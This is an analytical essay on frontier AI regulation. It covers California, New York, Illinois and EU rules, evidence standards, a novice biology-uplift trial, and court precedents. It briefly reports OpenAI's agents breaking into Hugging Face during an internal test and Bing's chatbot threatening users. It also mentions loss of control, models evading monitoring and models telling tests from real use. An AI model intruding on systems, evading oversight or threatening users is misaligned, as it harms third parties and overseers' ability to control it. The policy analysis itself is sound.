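The list of conduct also leaves out some disasters that most people would call catastrophic. If a model that helps engineers run a dam makes a mistake and 200 people drown, the death toll is high enough to meet the threshold, but the model has not built a weapon, escaped control or done anything resembling murder. SB 1047 might have covered this disaster through its references to gross negligence and to harms of comparable severity.

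Both bills exclude dangers that a model does not add to. SB 1047 excluded information available from any source except the large models it covered, so a developer could have argued that its model only repeated information available from a small free model. A developer cannot make that argument under SB 53, which excludes information if people can find it in substantially similar form somewhere other than a foundation model, meaning a general-purpose model of any size.

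The reporting duty is much narrower in SB 53 than it was in SB 1047. SB 1047 would have required a report within 72 hours of an event that demonstrably increased the risk of critical harm, such as a model acting on its own in ways no user had requested. Under SB 53, a model's escape from control counts as a critical safety incident if it kills or injures someone. If no one is killed or injured, the main remaining ground for reporting is that a model deceived its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

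The break-in at Hugging Face illustrates the difference. OpenAI's agents injured nobody and caused far less than $1 billion in damage. They exploited flaws in a shared service, but it is debatable whether that counts as deceiving OpenAI. A lawyer for the company could plausibly advise that California's law did not require a report. That advice would have been much riskier under SB 1047. The findings in California's law stress early warning, but its definition may exclude one of the clearest warnings so far.

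### The versions in New York and Illinois

New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in December 2025 on condition that the legislature change it. She objected that the bill imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The original bill would have banned large developers from releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The amended version, signed in March 2026, removes that ban and adopts California's definition of catastrophic risk.

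The amending bill, the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), has ten findings, most of them close to California's. The finding on danger states that advanced AI could pose catastrophic risks but omits California's examples of hacking, biological attacks and loss of control. This probably makes little difference in court, since the definition of catastrophic risk lists the same dangers. New York's requirements are stricter than California's. Developers have 72 hours to report an incident, and a new office in the Department of Financial Services can make rules and require further disclosures. Another New York State Senate bill would go further by having the office set minimum standards for developers' frameworks, to prevent "unreasonable levels of catastrophic risk".

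The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315), enacted in July 2026, has no findings between its title and its definitions. Another bill in the Illinois General Assembly did include findings like California's. The nearest substitute for findings in SB 315 is a statement by its sponsor about a responsibility to confront catastrophic risks, published in the Illinois Senate Democrats' *Edly-Allen's landmark AI safety law to address catastrophic risks*.

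Of the three laws in force or due to take effect, Illinois's imposes the heaviest duty, an annual independent audit. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* notes that neither California nor New York has anything like it. The auditor checks whether a developer has met the Act's requirements, including whether it followed its own framework, so a developer with a weak framework could still pass.

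| | SB 1047 (vetoed) | SB 53, California | RAISE Act, New York | SB 315, Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Danger named in findings | Weapons of mass destruction and cyberweapons | Hacking, biological attacks, loss of control | "Catastrophic risks", without examples | No findings before the definitions |
| Size of harm | Mass casualties or, for most categories, $500 million | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion | Same as SB 53 | Same as SB 53 |
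| Single incident | Not required | Required | Required | Required |
| Ban on release | If the risk is unreasonable | None | None | None |
| Outside audit | Annual | None | None | Annual, from 2028 |
| Deadline for reporting incidents | 72 hours | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Maximum penalty | 10% of computing cost, then 30% | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million |
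| Start | Never | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027; framework in 2028 |

The length of a bill's findings is unrelated to how strict its duties are. A California bill that could have stopped a release included one sentence on danger, while one that mostly requires publication included sixteen findings. Illinois added an audit requirement and gave no findings. The lack of findings would matter mainly if a developer challenged a duty to publish as a restriction on speech.

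### Why duties on developers need their own ground

A rule about a particular use of AI is justified in large part by that use. New York City makes employers audit hiring software because they use it to reject people, and an employer that never uses such software doesn't have to audit anything. A duty on a developer applies before anyone has used the model, whatever they will use it for. A company whose customers mostly write emails still has to assess whether its model could help someone make a nerve agent. Supporters of such a duty therefore have to explain why the law should not wait and regulate the dangerous use instead.

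One reason to regulate developers is that the law cannot easily reach the most dangerous users. An employer can be found, has a reputation to protect, and will usually obey an order to stop using a tool, but a terrorist will not register as a high-risk user, and punishing him after an attack does not undo the deaths. Some dangers also arise without an outside user. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during an internal test, and a thief who copies a model's weights can run it without the developer's filters. Only the developer can prevent such an attack or theft, so the state laws also cover internal use and the security of unreleased models.

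These arguments justify placing duties on developers, but they don't show which ones. The laws use computation as an imperfect stand-in for danger. Training methods improve, so later models need less computation for the same ability. If the amount needed fell by a factor of three each year, an ability that took 10<sup>26</sup> operations in one year would take about 1.1 × 10<sup>25</sup> two years later, well below the threshold. The state laws also apply only to general-purpose models, so a model built solely to design proteins is exempt however large it is. President Biden's executive order, by contrast, had a lower threshold for models trained mainly on biological data.

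A large advantage of a computation threshold is that a company knows roughly how much computation it will use before training begins. A rule covering "models able to help with weapons" would target the danger more directly, but nobody could tell which models it covered without testing them, and the law is partly meant to make companies do that testing. A threshold is easier to defend if it decides only who has to check for danger. SB 1047 also worked this way, since its ban depended on unreasonable risk and not on size alone. Newsom's criticism that the threshold missed some models was fair, but his objection to the ones it covered was less so.

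### Systemic risk in the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act defines the danger much more broadly. A *systemic risk* is one specific to the "high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose models, meaning abilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The risk must significantly affect the EU market, either because the models reach so many people or because of foreseeable harm to public health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. It must also be able to spread at scale to the products and services that companies build on the model. The definition sets no minimum number of deaths or amount of financial damage, and the harm need not come from one incident.

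EU laws state their purposes in recitals, which are numbered paragraphs before the binding articles. Recital 110 of the AI Act lists risks such as major accidents, weapons, offensive hacking, loss of control and models that copy themselves. It also lists harmful bias and discrimination, disinformation, and harm to privacy. Judges can use recitals to interpret an article but not to override it. Here, the article already mentions fundamental rights.

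The Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations, one-tenth of the American threshold, has high-impact capabilities. A developer may try to show that its model is less dangerous than its size suggests, and the European Commission may designate a smaller model that it considers dangerous enough. These provisions partly answer Newsom's complaint that size is not the same as risk. Since August 2025, developers of models with systemic risk have had to test them, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and secure the models.

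The Act leaves the details largely to a Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted and the Commission published in July 2025. Signing is voluntary, but a developer that doesn't sign has to show by other means that it meets its duties. The Code names four risks that every signatory must assess:

- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks or accidents;
- loss of control, where people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down a model;
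- cyber offence, where a model makes serious attacks on computer systems easier;
- harmful manipulation, where a model distorts the beliefs or behaviour of large groups or of people who make high-stakes decisions.

If a signatory finds a risk unacceptable, it must reduce the risk before proceeding and may have to withhold the model. The Code thus includes a version of the limit on release that California and New York dropped.

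### Must a regime built for catastrophe cover discrimination?

Early drafts of the Code also required developers to assess the risk of large-scale discrimination. The third draft, in March 2025, moved it to a list of risks that developers need only consider. Members of the European Parliament who had negotiated the Act protested to the Commission that the drafters were narrowing a law the legislature had already agreed. Civil society groups likewise objected to making it largely optional to assess risks to fundamental rights.

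This raises the question of whether a system built around the most dangerous models must also cover discrimination. Usually the question is the reverse, whether a rule against discrimination can cover catastrophe.

Supporters of the change could point to the word "specific" in the Act's definition. A simple program trained on old hiring records can discriminate, so discrimination is not specific to the most capable models. It also depends heavily on how an employer uses the software, and the Act's separate duties for hiring tools apply more directly to that use.

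The critics had the stronger argument about legal reach, because the definition and the recital both mention harms of this kind. They also had a practical point about scale. Suppose a woman applies to 20 employers, and each has a 70% chance of rejecting her. If the decisions are independent, the chance that all 20 reject her is 0.7<sup>20</sup>, or about 0.08%. If every employer relies on the same model and it gives the same answer each time, the chance is 70%. With real employers, the chance would fall somewhere in between. No single employer could see the pattern, but the developer of the shared model might.

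Tests for weapons would not necessarily have reduced such bias. A developer would have needed a separate assessment, perhaps submitting pairs of CVs that differ only in the applicant's sex. That could reveal a preference built into the model, but not one that arises from an employer's own instructions or data.

The final Code is a compromise under which signatories must still look for other systemic risks, and consider rights such as non-discrimination and privacy when they do, but each developer makes the initial judgement about whether such a risk is systemic. Developers do not have that choice for the four named risks. The problem does not arise under the American state laws, because the kinds of conduct in their definition of catastrophic risk do not include unlawful discrimination.

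### How federal plans sort state laws by harm

A legislature can also let the type of harm determine which level of government makes the rules. California's SB 53 prevents cities and counties from adopting their own rules on how frontier developers manage catastrophic risk, but a city could still require bias audits of hiring software.

Federal policymakers are debating which state AI laws a federal rule should override, or *pre-empt*. In July 2025 the US Senate voted 99–1 against a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws that made few distinctions among them. The Trump administration then tried a more selective approach. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) reports that an executive order of 11 December 2025 created a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws in court. The order also denied some federal broadband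 money to states with "onerous" AI laws.

The order singled out Colorado's law on algorithmic discrimination for criticism. It also called for a federal bill that would leave some state laws in place, including those on child safety and on state governments' own use of AI. The White House's legislative framework of 20 March 2026 kept much of this division. It would preserve general laws against fraud and protections for children, but stop states from regulating AI development or penalising developers for other people's unlawful use of their models. A state could then prosecute someone who used a model to plan an attack, but could not punish the developer for failing to guard against such use.

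These plans therefore spare child safety laws most consistently, though a bill that combines child safety with other subjects may not benefit. Utah's HB 286 would have required large developers to publish a public safety plan and, if their chatbots were likely to attract minors, a child protection plan. According to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026), the White House opposed the whole bill in February 2026, and the bill died in the state senate.

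An executive order or a framework cannot cancel a state statute by itself, so the administration needs Congress or a court. A House draft from June 2026 would have suspended state laws on AI development for three years, according to GovTech's *Proposed Federal AI Bill Would Pre-empt States for 3 Years* (2026). The FRONTIER Act, which a Republican and a Democrat introduced in July, is narrower. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reports that it covers developers of models above 10<sup>26</sup> operations. The act would bar states from placing new substantive duties on AI developers in risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting, which are the main subjects of the laws in California, New York and Illinois.

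The bill would keep state rules that protect minors, rules for companies that use AI, and laws that apply to everyone. Whether a rule stays in force would depend partly on the harm it addresses and partly on who must comply. New York City could still require employers to audit hiring software, but Illinois might be unable to add to its requirements for developers.

There is a reasonable case for treating catastrophic risk as a federal matter, because epidemics cross state borders and developers train one model for the whole country. Doug Fiefia, the Republican who wrote the Utah bill, partly agrees. *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) reports that he said at a panel in December 2026 that states should keep authority over children's online safety, deepfakes and fraud, while the federal government deals with catastrophic risks that cross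 state lines. He still opposed a three-year freeze because AI changes too quickly.

The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a trade group, also argues from cost. It estimates that overriding state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion by 2035, including about $561 billion in extra tax revenue from faster adoption of AI. Broadband Breakfast notes that the figure rests on the group's own assumptions. The estimate also covers all state AI laws, so it is weak evidence of the cost of a few laws that apply only to the largest developers.

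Congress has no catastrophic-risk law to replace the states' laws, which weakens the federal case. If it removed the states' power to legislate before passing its own law, developers would face neither state nor federal requirements on catastrophic risk. Representative Lori Trahan, the FRONTIER Act's Democratic sponsor, proposed in November 2026 to turn its pre-emption clause into a minimum standard, so that more protective state laws would survive. That would avoid the gap, but courts would have to decide which state laws were more protective. The answer would not be obvious if, for example, a federal law required reports within 48 hours but only after an injury, while a state allowed 72 hours but included near misses.

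Trahan had not released the full text by the end of November. Democrats won majorities in both chambers in the midterm elections, but Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) report in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that it is still unclear what form any AI legislation will take. In early December 2026 there was no comprehensive federal law, California's Act was in force, and New York's and Illinois's Acts were due to begin taking effect on 1 January 2027.

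## How much evidence is needed to act before a catastrophe has happened?

Officials who want to regulate fraud can count cases to see how common it is and whether a rule is reducing it. If banks record 10,000 voice-cloning scams one year and 9,000 the next, the fall is almost certainly real, because chance alone would usually move such a count by only about 100. No AI catastrophe has happened, so California's legislature had none to count and instead cited testimony and an experts' report when it passed SB 53.

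A record without disasters is also weak evidence of safety. Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, recall that the space shuttle Challenger had nine successful launches before its last one in 1986, and that those successes led engineers to neglect warnings. Suppose every flight had the same chance p of disaster. The chance of nine safe flights in a row is then

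(1 − p)<sup>9</sup>

If the chance of disaster on each flight, p, were above about 28%, nine safe flights in a row would be less than 5% likely. By the usual statistical convention, the record rules out only those values of p, so it is compatible with a one-in-four chance of disaster on every flight.

By the same calculation, it would take almost 300 years without an AI catastrophe to rule out a 1% yearly chance of one, even if the technology did not change. A rule that halved that chance would raise the likelihood of a decade without catastrophe only from 90% to 95%, so no one could tell from the record whether the rule had worked.

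### What can stand in for incident counts

Regulators have five main substitutes, and each can mislead them.

| Evidence | What it involves | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Threat model | Analysts list the steps that an attacker or a misbehaving system would have to complete, and ask which ones AI makes easier. | They may miss a route that nobody has thought of. |
| Capability test | Testers give a model questions or tasks and often compare its score with experts' scores. | A high score may not translate into practical help, and some models can tell a test from real use. |
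| Controlled trial | Researchers give the model to some people at random and compare them with people who lack it. | Trials are slow and often small, and the models they test soon become outdated. |
| Near miss | Investigators study a minor incident that could have been much worse. | The company usually learns of it first and may tell nobody. |
| Expert judgement | Specialists estimate how likely a disaster is. | They disagree widely, and many may share the same mistake. |

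*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer et al., 2025), which Newsom requested around the time he vetoed SB 1047, defends the use of such evidence. It points out that nobody needs to watch a nuclear weapon explode to predict that it would cause extensive harm. The comparison is only partly fair, because physicists can predict an explosion from a well-tested theory, and nobody has a comparable theory of what an AI model will do. Threat models, tests and trials are more persuasive in combination. A threat model identifies the ability that matters, a test shows whether the model has it, and a trial shows whether people can use it.

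### Marginal risk

*Marginal risk* is the risk that an AI system adds to what people could already do without it. Attackers can already use search engines and textbooks, and learn from each other. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) sets out six steps for assessing the marginal risk of open models, whose developers publish the weights. It compares them with closed models and with older technology such as web search.

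1. *Identify the threat.* Name the misuse, how it would happen, who would attempt it and what resources they have.
2. *Establish the existing risk.* Work out how much of this danger people face without the model.
3. *Describe the existing defences.* These may be technical, such as spam filters, or legal, such as criminal penalties.
4. *Look for evidence of marginal risk.* Ask whether the model adds a new danger or defeats a defence, or only duplicates what attackers already have.
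5. *Ask how easily people could defend against the new risk.* Defences can change too, and the model itself may improve them.
6. *State the uncertainties and assumptions.* An assessment may depend, for example, on how quickly models improve.

Kapoor and colleagues checked seven earlier studies of misuse against these steps and found six incomplete. They concluded that none of the six was enough by itself to show an increased risk, but did not conclude that the six were wrong.

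They then examined two harms. They found little marginal risk in using open models to search for software flaws, since attackers had long had automated tools for this and defenders could use the models too. But they found a considerable marginal risk from fake sexual images. People without technical skill could use an adapted model to make images of a particular woman, and the software ran on an ordinary laptop, so nobody could withdraw it.

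The first result dates from February 2024 and is now outdated. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents found flaws on their own and broke into Hugging Face. Those agents ran on closed models, but the break-in shows how much the underlying ability has grown. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) warns that a comparison made at a model's release cannot establish how much harm the model will do later, partly because users may remove its safeguards. It also reports that most evaluations still do not systematically compare models with existing tools.

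How much risk a model appears to add can depend on the baseline. Suppose each of five successive models makes an attack 20% more likely to succeed than the one before. Each developer can truthfully say that its model adds little to what is already available, but the fifth model makes success about 2.5 times as likely as it was before the first (1.2<sup>5</sup> ≈ 2.5). To detect this cumulative increase, a regulator has to keep comparing new models with a world that has no such models.

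The framework also suits misuse much better than loss of control. Kapoor and colleagues set aside AI takeover scenarios and acknowledge that their method does not cover unforeseen dangers. If an AI system escapes its developer's control, there is no earlier version of the danger to subtract, so nearly all of the risk is marginal.

### A laboratory trial with 153 novices

For biological weapons, experts have disagreed most about the fourth step. Kapoor and colleagues cite two early studies in which language models did not significantly improve people's access to the information needed for a biological attack, compared with the internet alone. But making a virus is much harder than reading about one, so Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested people in a laboratory for *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*.

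The study's 153 participants were mostly undergraduates with almost no laboratory experience. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, they worked alone on tasks that resemble the steps for making a virus from its genetic sequence. The researchers randomly assigned 77 of them to use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without safety classifiers. The other 76 had the internet without AI. Participants received no protocol and had to choose their materials from a list that included irrelevant ones.

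The core sequence had three tasks: growing human cells, assembling DNA and producing a type of virus that doctors use in gene therapy. Four of the 77 people with AI completed it (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without (6.6%). The ratio of the first rate to the second is 0.79 (95% confidence interval: 0.24 to 2.62).

If 66 of every 1,000 novices would succeed with the internet alone, that interval allows for anywhere from 16 to 172 successes with AI. The trial is therefore compatible with models hindering novices or more than doubling their success rate. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it. They calculate that, because so few people succeeded, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds.

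Smaller measures favoured the group with AI. In the cell-growing task, 69% of them succeeded, compared with 55% of the others, a difference that narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance (P = 0.059). They also succeeded about six days sooner, and a larger share of them completed 21 of the 22 steps tracked. In an analysis added afterwards, Hong and colleagues pooled all the tasks and estimated that AI made success at a typical task 1.42 times as likely, with a range from 0.74 to 2.62. The upper limit matches the earlier one by coincidence.

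The models were least useful for assembling DNA, where they often suggested the wrong sequences or reagents. Both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single model, perhaps because videos show the physical technique.

Hong and colleagues caution against treating their result as a worst case. An attacker could spend longer than eight weeks or learn to use the models better, and newer systems for biologists make fewer of the DNA sequence errors that held participants back. A trained biologist might also recognise bad advice that a novice would follow. However, a real attacker would face obstacles that the trial removed, because the researchers supplied the laboratory and materials and let people practise the steps separately.

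The trial is also a rare check on expert judgement. In a companion survey, specialists and skilled forecasters predicted success rates of 12% without AI and 27% with it. They overestimated both rates, and the large effect they expected did not appear. An official who had relied on the survey alone would have been too confident that these particular models were dangerous.

### The developers' own assessments

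Developers' tests of the same generation of models were more alarming. Bommasani and colleagues report that OpenAI's o3 outperformed 94% of expert virologists. In April 2025, OpenAI wrote that its models were "on the cusp" of giving novices meaningful help with known biological threats. A month later, Anthropic added safeguards to Claude Opus 4 because it could not rule out that the model needed them. Participants in the trial could use both o3 and Claude Opus 4.

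The two kinds of evidence are compatible, since a model can answer a virologist's written questions well and still fail to help a beginner keep cells alive. The developers and the researchers also placed the burden of proof differently. Hong and colleagues asked whether their data showed that models help and found no significant effect on the core sequence, while Anthropic asked whether it could rule out serious help and decided that it could not. With an interval from 0.24 to 2.62, both conclusions can be true of the same model.

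Much of the argument about evidence is about whether regulators should wait for proof of harm or require proof of safety before release. If they wait for proof that a hiring tool discriminates, some applicants will suffer harm that a court can later remedy. But waiting for proof that a model might help someone start an epidemic could mean waiting until the epidemic happens. However, developers can hardly ever rule out every danger, so a law that required them to do so before release would work as a ban.

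A company assessing its own model may play down a danger to avoid regulation or stress it to advertise how capable the model is, and outsiders often cannot repeat the tests. These assessments also go out of date quickly. Developers have released more capable models since the trial, so its small effects do not show how much help a novice could get now.

### The dispute over "evidence-based" policy

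People who call for "evidence-based" AI policy mean different things by it. Bommasani and colleagues count simulations, deliberate attacks on a model and comparisons with other industries as evidence, as well as harms that have already happened. Following an earlier *International AI Safety Report*, they separate risks with established evidence of harm, such as scams, bias and fake sexual images, from risks where the evidence is unclear but growing, such as biological attacks, AI-enabled hacking and loss of control.

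For the second group, they recommend rules that would produce better evidence: disclosure by developers, testing by outsiders, reporting of harmful events, and protection for whistleblowers. Their historical examples include tobacco companies, which suppressed independent research, and energy companies, whose own documents described the risks of climate change. They stress that AI companies do not necessarily share those companies' motives.

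Bommasani and 16 others argued in a 2024 article, quoted by Casper and colleagues, that risks should "meet a high evidentiary standard" before policymakers adopt "highly committal" policies. Casper and colleagues accept that evidence is indispensable, but they worry that such language can become a reason to do nothing. They compare it with the calls for more research that helped delay action on smoking and global warming.

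Their main argument depends on a distinction between two kinds of rule. *Substantive regulation* limits what a developer may do with a system, for example by forbidding its release. *Process regulation* governs how the developer works, for example by requiring it to assess risks and record the results. Uncertainty can be a legitimate reason to postpone a substantive rule, but they argue that it is a reason to adopt a process rule, because the rule would help to reduce it.

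They list 15 goals for governments that want better evidence, including registering frontier models, requiring internal and independent risk assessments, documenting security and shutdown procedures, protecting whistleblowers, and reporting incidents. Their February 2025 comparison of seven jurisdictions found that the EU had adopted most of the goals at least in part, while the United States had fully adopted only one, a government AI institute. California has since enacted several of the others in SB 53.

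Casper and colleagues also argue that waiting will not produce fair evidence. For example, Microsoft's Bing chatbot threatened some users in 2023, and the company never published a report explaining why. Lawyers commonly advise firms not to write down dangers, because an opponent could use the documents in court. If every developer had to keep records of dangers, a careful company would no longer put itself at a disadvantage by keeping them.

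This reasoning is convincing for duties such as registration and incident reporting, which impose a small burden compared with what officials could learn. But a process rule does not always produce useful evidence. Some of the audits produced under New York's bias audit law, which is a process rule, were unreliable, so someone has to check the records. The distinction is also less clear in practice, because a test that takes six months delays a release by six months.

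### The case for waiting

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who both worked on the marginal-risk framework, reject probability estimates for catastrophes from future AI. Their reason, quoted by Casper and colleagues, is that there is "no past data to calibrate our predictions". An insurer can estimate the chance of a car crash from millions of earlier ones, and an astronomer can calculate an asteroid's path. Someone who puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at 5% has no comparable data or calculation, so Narayanan and Kapoor do not want governments to impose costly restrictions based on such an estimate.

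The investor Martin Casado goes further, arguing that governments should keep their existing rules until they understand the marginal risks, which he says people still discuss mainly as hypotheticals (quoted in Casper et al.).

Writers on law and economics make a related argument by comparing the harm from regulating something harmless with the harm from failing to regulate something dangerous. Frank Easterbrook's *The Limits of Antitrust* (1984) argued that courts should worry more about forbidding a useful business practice than about allowing a harmful one, because a mistaken precedent would survive, while competition would eventually erode a wrongly allowed monopoly. By the same logic, an unnecessary licensing law might protect large AI companies from rivals for decades, while a company that sells a faulty chatbot soon loses customers or pays damages.

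The argument works well for the faulty chatbot but poorly for an epidemic, because markets can't correct a failure to act once the epidemic has happened. AI rules have also been easier to remove than the argument assumes, as Colorado's 2024 Act and President Biden's reporting duty show. The argument still applies to heavy restrictions, which could delay medicines and other benefits that people would never know they had missed.

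The two sides are closest on reporting. Narayanan co-wrote the 2024 article, which also called for registration and incident reporting, and he and Kapoor have since written in favour of monitoring how AI fails. They disagree with Casper and colleagues more about what to do before the evidence is available than about gathering it.

A sensible rule would require more specific evidence as the burden on the developer increases. A plausible threat model is enough to justify asking a developer to run a test. A regulator should have a result about the AI model itself, or a closely related one, before stopping its release.

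A legislature could set the trigger in advance, for example by requiring extra safeguards if a trial shows that novices succeed twice as often with a model as without it. It would also have to set a minimum trial size, because a developer that ran too small a trial could easily miss the effect and claim to have complied. By a standard calculation, a trial needs at least 500 participants to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in the success rate from 6.6% to 13.2%. That is more than three times as many as Hong and colleagues had.

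### Significant risk and the *Benzene* case

The standard of proof that American courts apply to precautions depends on who imposes the duty and what it requires a company to do.

In 1978 OSHA, the workplace safety regulator, cut the limit for benzene in workplace air from 10 parts per million to one. Benzene causes leukaemia at high concentrations. The agency reasoned that, since nobody had identified a safe level, employers should reduce exposure as far as feasible. Two years later, in the *Benzene* case, the Supreme Court rejected the new limit. The main opinion, by Justice John Paul Stevens, held that the agency first had to find a significant risk at the existing level.

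Stevens wrote, for example, that a one-in-a-billion chance of dying of cancer from a drink of chlorinated water is plainly not significant, but that a one-in-1,000 chance of dying from regularly breathing petrol vapour might be. He did not demand anything close to scientific certainty, and he allowed the agency to make cautious assumptions if reputable scientists supported them. After re-examining the evidence, OSHA estimated in 1987 that a working lifetime of exposure at the old limit would cause 95 extra leukaemia deaths per 1,000 workers, compared with 10 at the lower limit, which it then adopted again.

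The decision interprets one federal statute, so it does not restrict Congress or state legislatures. It would matter most if a federal agency used a general safety law to make developers change or withhold their models. OSHA could extrapolate from the deaths of workers who had breathed a lot of benzene, but an AI agency would have no victims to extrapolate from and would have to argue from threat models, tests and near misses. The developer's lawyers would cite the trial by Hong and colleagues.

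Congress can set a lower standard of evidence through the wording of a statute. In *Ethyl Corp. v. EPA* (1976), a federal appeals court upheld limits on lead in petrol although the evidence of harm was incomplete, because the statute covered emissions that "will endanger" public health. The judges reasoned that danger depends on both the probability and the severity of harm, so a small chance of a great harm can qualify, as can a large chance of a small one. A statute on catastrophic AI risk could explicitly adopt that reasoning.

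### Harms that are more than conjecture

When legislatures or agencies require companies to publish information, they must comply with the First Amendment, which limits the government's power to make people speak. Courts are fairly lenient when a company has to disclose plain facts about its own products, but they can still ask for evidence of a problem. In *NIFLA v. Becerra* (2018), the Supreme Court ruled against a California law that made unlicensed pregnancy centres post notices saying they were unlicensed, partly because the state's justification was "purely hypothetical". In an earlier case on cable television, the Court had said that the harms a government cites must be "real, not merely conjectural".

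A developer could argue that an AI catastrophe is conjecture by definition. The state could answer that a risk can be real before anyone dies from it, and point to near misses and the developers' own warnings. No appeals court seems to have decided such a case about AI, but xAI's constitutional challenge to California's AB 2013 is under way. Swift (2026) reports that it is the first lawsuit of its kind against a state's AI disclosure rules to reach a federal appeals court.

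AB 2013 requires developers of generative AI to publish a summary of their training data. In early March 2026 a federal judge, Jesus Bernal, refused xAI's request to block it. According to The Volokh Conspiracy's *California AI Model Training Disclosure Law Likely Doesn't Violate First Amendment* (2026), he treated the summaries as commercial speech that helps people decide which model to use. xAI argued that the state's real aim was to influence its models' output, but the judge found nothing in the statute's wording to suggest this. Mondaq's *When Courts Become The Regulator* emphasises that he ruled only that xAI had not shown it was likely to win, not that the law was constitutional.

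The appeal could affect more than training data. Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws* reports that Bernal applied an intermediate level of scrutiny, and that California wants the appeals court to use a more lenient one, which would also protect other disclosure laws. The court heard the case on 18 November 2026 and had published no decision by 28 November, according to Popular AI (2026), in *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?*

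Even if California successfully defends AB 2013, that might not fully protect SB 53. The state defends AB 2013 as a way to inform customers, which is an ordinary consumer-protection reason. SB 53 requires developers to explain how they assess and reduce catastrophic risk, and most of the people who would benefit are not customers deciding what to buy. California would therefore need a separate public-safety argument for SB 53, supported by evidence.

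This became more urgent on 9 November 2026, when the same appeals court ruled on two California laws that require companies to report on emissions and climate risks. National Law Review's *Split Decision* (2026) reports that a divided panel let the state demand figures for a company's own emissions and for the energy it buys, because these are facts about its operations. But the judges found that the state probably could not require reports on climate-related financial risk, which call for subjective, forward-looking judgements on a politically contested issue. They also thought the state could have encouraged voluntary disclosure instead. Morrison Foerster's *Ninth Circuit Leaves Core California Emissions Disclosures in Place* (2026) predicts that the risk reports will remain on hold for the foreseeable future.

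By analogy with the climate case, a duty to report a security breach or publish a test result should be relatively safe from legal challenge, while a duty to publish a forecast of catastrophic risk is more vulnerable. SB 53 contains both kinds of duty. California could distinguish the climate case by noting that a developer is assessing its own product, and by citing the legislature's finding that voluntary disclosures had been inconsistent and incomplete. These are good arguments, but the climate decision is preliminary and concerns a different subject, so it is hard to predict how much weight courts will give it.

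A second lawsuit by xAI could affect more than disclosure requirements. Baker Botts' *xAI Sues to Enjoin Colorado's AI Act Before June 30 Effective Date* (2026) reports that the company challenged Colorado's original Act in April, shortly before the state replaced it. According to JURIST's *Colorado sued by xAI over supposed constitutional violations in new AI bill*, xAI claimed that developing a model is an "expressive act". If courts accepted this, developers could invoke the First Amendment against duties to retrain a model or change its instructions, and the state might need strong evidence of harm to justify those duties too.

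### Likelihood and cost in *MetLife*

After the 2008 financial crisis, Congress let a council of federal regulators place a company under stricter supervision if its financial distress could threaten the stability of the whole financial system. In 2014 the council chose the insurer MetLife. A federal judge, Rosemary Collyer, cancelled the decision in 2016. The council had considered what would follow if MetLife were in distress, but not how likely that was, although the council had said in its own guidance that it would. It had also refused to consider what the stricter supervision would cost MetLife. On the question of cost, Collyer relied on *Michigan v. EPA*, the Supreme Court's decision on mercury from power plants.

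The ruling is most relevant to laws that would let officials single out a company or model as especially dangerous. California, New York and Illinois mostly avoid the problem because their legislatures set computation and revenue thresholds in the statutes. But a threshold misses small, dangerous models, and the obvious remedy is to let an agency designate them individually. An agency that assumed a model had escaped control and then calculated the damage would repeat the council's mistake. It would have to address how likely the escape was, and its evidence would be weakest on that question.

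*MetLife* is a limited precedent. One trial judge decided it, relying partly on a promise in the council's guidance, and the government dropped its appeal in 2018. In 2019 the council committed itself to assessing likelihood and costs, but it withdrew those commitments in 2023. An AI agency could similarly avoid promising to estimate a probability when it cannot do so, but a court might still require it to consider the cost.

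## How can a rule's cost be weighed against a catastrophe of unknown probability?

A court that follows *MetLife* may expect an agency to consider how likely a disaster is and what it would cost to prevent it. Economists combine the two in one comparison. A rule pays if

(probability × loss × share of risk removed) + other benefits > cost

The probability, other benefits and cost are all yearly figures. "Other benefits" include any ordinary harm that the rule prevents. For AI, the agency will rarely know the probability, but it can rearrange the formula to find the probability at which the rule would just pay for itself:

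break-even probability = (cost − other benefits) ÷ (loss × share of risk removed)

### A worked example

A hypothetical rule on testing and security costs $500 million a year and removes a tenth of the risk of a catastrophe that would cost $1 trillion. If the rule has no other benefits, it breaks even when the yearly probability of the catastrophe is 0.5%, or one every 200 years on average. If the loss were only $1 billion, roughly where California's definition of catastrophic risk begins, it would break even only if there were five such events a year.

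Now suppose the rule also prevents $450 million of ordinary harm a year, such as theft by hackers. The reduction in catastrophic risk then has to justify only the remaining $50 million of the rule's annual cost, and the break-even probability for the $1 trillion loss falls from 0.5% to 0.05%. This assumes that the same precautions produce both benefits and that the agency may count both. The legal dispute over mercury was about the second assumption.

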